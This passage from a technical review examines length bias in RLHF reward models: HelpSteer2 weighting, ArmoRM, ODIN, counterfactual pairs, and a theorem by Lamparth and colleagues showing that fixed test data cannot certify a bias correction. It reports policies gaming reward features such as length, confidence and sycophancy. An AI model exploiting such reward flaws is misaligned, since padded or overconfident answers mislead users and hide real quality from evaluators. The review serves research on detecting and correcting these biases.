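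Raters judge verbosity by comparing an answer's length with what the prompt called for, so two answers with the same token count can get different ratings. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a yes or no. "No" gets a verbosity of 0, while an eight-word sentence with the same meaning gets 2 and a lower helpfulness rating. But the top verbosity rating applies whether the extra length is repetition or "rich and insightful detail", so a low rating isn't always better.

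Their reward model has one linear output per attribute and is trained with a squared-error loss against the ratings. Since each output has its own target, swapping length and quality between outputs would increase the loss. The ratings are also comparable across prompts, so no free per-prompt constant can hide a length effect in a pooled correlation.

But a separate verbosity output doesn't stop the helpfulness output from rewarding length. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's largest reward model trained on this data, says such models are better at telling real helpfulness from mere length, but it gives no measurement of this. If this is true, the ratings may be the main reason. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer set. By the formula at the start of this section, ignoring verbosity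 would lose less than half a percent of the variance in helpfulness.

That low figure is an average over all prompts. If verbosity helped on half of them and hurt on the other half, the correlation could be near zero even though verbosity mattered a great deal on each one. ALBM's weight could represent this, unlike a fixed weight.

To turn the five outputs into one reward, Wang and colleagues use a weighted sum, with these weights:

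| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |

The paper prints the first weight as "0, 3", apparently a typo for 0.3. In the 70B model, two extra points of verbosity cancel one extra point of correctness. The weights come from a search, apparently for the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The two models scored 92.0% and 88.8% on it. The negative weights therefore reflect what raises accuracy on RewardBench, which may not be what users want.

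When training policies, Wang and colleagues discarded the verbosity component, as ODIN does, instead of using its negative weight. They used only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with the 70B weights, for PPO and for choosing the pairs for a second round of DPO. The PPO policy averaged 1,497 characters, slightly below the SFT model's 1,514, but it was trained for only 64 steps.

They also used the ratings as targets, through a method called SteerLM. The reward model predicts ratings for a dataset of responses, and a language model learns to write responses that match given ratings. Developers can then request specific ratings, and Wang and colleagues chose a verbosity of 2 and a helpfulness of 4. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings in a related way, to test whether models can match many preference profiles.

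### Length coming back through other scores

NVIDIA's next reward model dropped the verbosity output. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five ratings. It was also simpler, because developers no longer had to choose weights. They then trained it further on preference pairs and used it to optimise Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose answers had averaged 1,729 characters. The average rose to 1,843 with PPO and to 2,200 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The REINFORCE policy also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.1% to 57.6%, and they take this as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. Without a run that penalised verbosity, it is hard to say how much of the text was needed.

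Scores for other qualities can unintentionally reward length. *HelpSteer2*'s correctness rating includes completeness, for instance, and a longer answer has more chances to be complete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect in policies trained on checklists. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over one training run, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Across 500 prompts at eight checkpoints, longer responses satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with satisfying items that require something to be absent. These are correlations, and the paper doesn't claim that the checklists caused the growth.

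Dropping the verbosity score does nothing about this. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, instead use it to correct the other scores. Their reward model, ArmoRM, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 19 outputs, trained on ratings from eight datasets. They found that most of the outputs were highly correlated with verbosity, so they adjust each one:

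$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose $\lambda_i$ to make the Spearman correlation between $r_i'$ and the verbosity score zero on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Spearman's coefficient gives no simple formula for $\lambda_i$. With Pearson's, $\lambda_i$ would follow the slope formula given earlier for a linear length penalty, with the verbosity score in place of length.

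A small network then uses the prompt to assign each adjusted score a weight. Safety can get a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a mathematics question. The length correction has to come first because the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so they can't cancel a length bonus that most of the scores share.

ALBM and ArmoRM both use prompt-dependent weights, but ArmoRM can't use them to restore a deserved length effect. If ArmoRM applies its adjustment to the verbosity score itself, the only $\lambda$ that removes the correlation is 1, which reduces the score to zero. In the example at the start of this section, with rated verbosity in place of length, ArmoRM's adjustment would lose the same 36% of the variance in quality.

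ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary reward model that supplied its backbone. The gain reflects the combined effects of 19 kinds of rating, the prompt-dependent weights and the verbosity correction. Wang and colleagues didn't test the correction separately or train a policy on the corrected score.

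## What a decorrelated score does not show about the policy

Developers measure the correlation between a score and length on a fixed set of answers. Hundreds of training updates then push the policy toward higher-scoring answers, which can be quite unlike any in that set, so a low correlation there may not hold for them. ODIN's two heads were trained on OpenAssistant conversations and never on the policy's answers, which began as Vicuna-7B's and kept changing.

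Lamparth and colleagues argue that a better test set can't close this gap. They prove that no measurement on fixed test data can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem to another bias or made the answers worse.

### Correcting a reward is an operation on it

Most theory about reward hacking starts with a flawed reward and considers what a policy does with it. Lamparth and colleagues study the repair instead: somebody notices a bias and edits the reward to remove it. They describe each answer by a few measurable features, such as length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The reward's reliance on these features is the set of coefficients in the best linear prediction of the reward from them:

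$$g(r;\mu) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\, r]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the column of feature values and $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts and answers used for the averages. The length coefficient is roughly how much the score rises per unit of length among answers that match on the other features. A mitigation is any operation that shrinks one coefficient on the test data. The simplest one subtracts $g_i\phi_i$ from the reward, where $\phi_i$ is the unwanted feature and $g_i$ is its coefficient. On the test data, this sets that coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

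ODIN constrains a plain correlation rather than a coefficient of this kind, and one can be zero when the other is not. If confident answers tend to be shorter and the quality score rewards confidence, the score can be uncorrelated with length only if it also rewards length enough to offset the effect of confidence.

The result depends on the answer distribution $\mu$. The subtraction makes the length coefficient zero on the test data, so checking the coefficient there is bound to give a good result. On the optimised policy's answers, the same corrected reward will usually have a different length coefficient and rely differently on other features.

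### What can happen after a correction

To classify the result, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained with the same $\beta$, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and at whether the average of any other spurious feature has shifted:

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
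| Rises | success | contaminated success |
| Unchanged | no effect | bias substitution, neutral |
| Falls | overcorrection | bias substitution, harmful |

They use "overcorrection" to mean any loss of quality without a shift in another bias. One cause, described in the previous section, is that the correction removes length effects that reflect real quality. Another is that the correction is in the right direction but too strong.

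### Four policies with the same test scores

The theorem covers benchmarks that use the original reward, the corrected reward, every feature and even the true quality of every test answer. There are four SFT models for which all such benchmarks give identical results, but policy training leads to a different outcome for each: success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection.

In the proof, each answer has three features with mean 0 and variance 1: length, confidence and real quality. The reward model adds them up, although only quality matters. In the test data the three are uncorrelated, so the correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality.

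The SFT model's answers also have normally distributed features, but there the features are correlated, with correlation matrix $\Sigma$. Multiplying a normal density by $\exp(w^\top\Phi/\beta)$, as the closed-form optimum requires for a reward with weights $w$, gives another normal density with mean $\Sigma w/\beta$. Changing the weights from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$ therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$, where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the SFT model's answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the four cases are:

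| Outcome | $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

A length bonus also rewards whatever goes with length in the SFT model's own answers. Removing the bonus therefore lowers quality if that model's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The test data contains neither pattern, so you can't tell from any statistic computed on it which one applies.

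Confidence falls in the row labelled substitution. The definition counts any shift in another spurious feature, including a reduction, though most people wouldn't call a reduction substituting one bias for another. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. With $\rho_{LC} = -0.5$ instead of 0.5, confidence would rise by 1 and the change in quality would be the same.

The result shows that test scores can't guarantee an outcome, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy outcomes under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO.

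The proof also depends on test data that differs from the SFT model's answers. If developers sample the test answers from the SFT model and know $\beta$, they can weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers that the SFT model rarely writes, which is also when length bias is most harmful.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

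Under a companion theorem, developers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every other spurious feature on both policies' answers. This is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the categories of outcome. The measurements are hard to get because developers need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's flaws and a list of the spurious features the policy might exploit. If they find no problem with the listed features, the policy may still be exploiting one they left out.

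Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run with the corrected reward, starting from at least two SFT models of different origins. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, they suggest repeating the experiment with only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction probably removed real information about quality.

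This last test is easy to apply to a two-head model. Developers could train policies on $r^Q + s\,r^L$ for several values of $s$ between 0 and 1. Setting $s = 0$ discards the length head, and it would be useful to know whether $s = 0.3$ does better.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

The evidence that this happens in real training comes from the GRPO experiment described earlier, which used a length penalty rather than a two-head model. The penalty cut accuracy on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran 600 updates with four random seeds for each value.

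For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave an answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right, and another language model marked the answers. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

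| Measure | Before GRPO | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
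| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or calibration, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the run with $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution, in which pressure moved from length to confidence. They found no significant change in sycophancy (last row).

The evidence is stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a move to confidence, although results varied a lot between seeds (the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%). Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the policy being wrong more often. Without the 4-point rise, the same run would count as overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave the policy's answers higher scores for confidence, though they expect it did.

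How much this implies for a two-head model depends on the size of the correction. Without a penalty, GRPO lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens. With a penalty of $\lambda = 8$, the average answer ended up 22 tokens shorter than the starting policy's, so the penalty removed far more length than the reward model had added. ODIN's correction may be milder because its length loss sets the size. But at the minimum of that loss, as shown earlier, the correction is also a fixed penalty per token.

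### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also reran two methods for removing length bias, the curve-fitting correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and the linear probe of Fein and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected its highest-scoring answer with and without correction. The AlpacaEval columns give the length-controlled win rate of the corrected selection over the uncorrected one, so 50% means no difference. The last three columns give the accuracy of the selected answers on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

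| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

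The calibration removed nearly all of the pooled correlation with length, yet it made the choices slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. The probe helped four of the five models. Both methods hurt the AllenAI model, the only one that, before any correction, gave lower scores to longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

Most of these differences are under two points. The comparison may also slightly favour the probe, since Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and the calibration ran with an untuned setting. Lamparth and colleagues didn't track confidence or sycophancy in this experiment, so by their own standard the probe's gains aren't confirmed successes either.

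### The verdict on ODIN, the product of experts and ALBM

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigation works and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. They classify ODIN, the product of experts, ALBM and ten other works as "not certified". Each of these works reported better results from its policies, but none tracked the full range of other biases that optimization might have amplified instead. Lamparth and colleagues classify a work as a failure only if quality fell in some reported setting, as it did for the policy that Bu and colleagues trained with balanced data.

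A preference for confident answers is the obvious bias to check. Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and found that all five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Hedges also make answers longer, so a length correction and the reward model's penalty on hedging both push a policy to hedge less.

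Sycophancy may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged the posters to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict, the verdict had no reliable link with the answer's length.

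### Changing the length and keeping the content

Correlations come from answers as people and models happened to write them. One can also deliberately change an answer's length and see whether the score moves. The mathematics test of Fein and colleagues, described in the previous section, does this with wordier versions of correct solutions. The older DeBERTa model favoured the wordy versions but did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length. Its results on the wordy versions alone would have suggested some skill in mathematics.

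Their repair uses the same pairs. They take the reward model's final internal state $h$ for many wordy correct answers and for many concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that separates wordy answers from concise ones. They then remove that direction from every state:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the score is a linear output $Wh$, the corrected score is $Wh - (Wp)(p^\top h)$. The subtracted term behaves like a length component and the rest like a quality component, so the probe turns an ordinary reward model into a two-component one without retraining. In the controlled test, removing the direction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. On RewardBench 2, however, it made one model's length bias worse. Fein and colleagues report that sycophancy and sensitivity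 to the writing style of particular models were hard to remove this way, so if a length correction pushed a policy towards sycophancy, a second probe might not fix it.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) object in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that ODIN's training never intervenes on length, so its two heads may suppress differences in style without separating wordiness from content. The evidence for ODIN doesn't rule this out, because Chen and colleagues never scored two versions of one answer that differed only in length.

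Kim and colleagues instead train on counterfactual pairs. When a reward model prefers a longer answer A to a shorter answer B, they have GPT-4o-mini shorten A to B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, they conclude that length decided the original comparison, and they add the shortened A and B as a training pair with B marked as better. They also have GPT-4o-mini degrade the content of A while keeping its length, and train the model to prefer the original A. For 47% of 49,861 pairs, the winner changed in more than half of the rewritten versions.

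These pairs may introduce a new shortcut. In both examples above, a response from the original data beats one that GPT-4o-mini rewrote, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o-mini's edits. Flips produced by lengthening B would weaken this shortcut, because the rewritten response would win, but Kim and colleagues don't say how many of their pairs were made that way.

They compared their method with ODIN, which they retrained on OpenLLaMA-3B. The last column gives accuracy on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer:

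| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Much shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| Baseline, retrained on counterfactual pairs | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

RewardBench compares two answers and RewardBench 2 compares four, so random guessing would score 50% and 25% respectively. None of these models does much better. The accuracy of about 50% in the last column is also chance level. Both methods removed a strong preference for long answers, but the table doesn't show that either model learned to recognise good answers.

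The counterfactual pairs look better when judged by the policies. PPO with the retrained reward model reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% with the baseline reward model, 17.0% for the SFT model and 12.2% for ODIN's policy. Both corrected policies wrote answers about half as long as the SFT model's, so brevity alone can't explain the gain. But Lamparth and colleagues note that the retraining of ODIN may have failed, since its policy ended up worse than the model it started from.

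Unlike a correlation, counterfactual pairs show whether length itself changes the score. But they are still a fixed set of answers, so the theorem also applies to them.

### What ODIN's matched-length comparison answers

In ODIN's defense, Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies trained with it, and both GPT-4 and the student raters preferred these to competing policies with the same average answer length. A policy can't win that comparison by writing more on average. The comparison also uses the policies' own answers, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. So however the quality head scores padded answers, training on it seems to have produced better answers than training with a length penalty.

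This only partly answers the objection, because the raters judged answers by reading them, and Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A policy that had become less wordy but more confident than it should be could do well with these raters. The human evaluation also compared the policy with one trained with a length penalty, so if both corrections made the answers more confident, the comparison would not show it.

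The matched policies also all started from the same Vicuna-7B model, while the theorem's four outcomes differ only in the SFT model. Chen and colleagues could check for a shift in confidence without training new policies. They could have the matched policies answer TriviaQA questions and state how sure they are, then compare the results with those of Vicuna-7B and the policies trained on the ordinary reward model.
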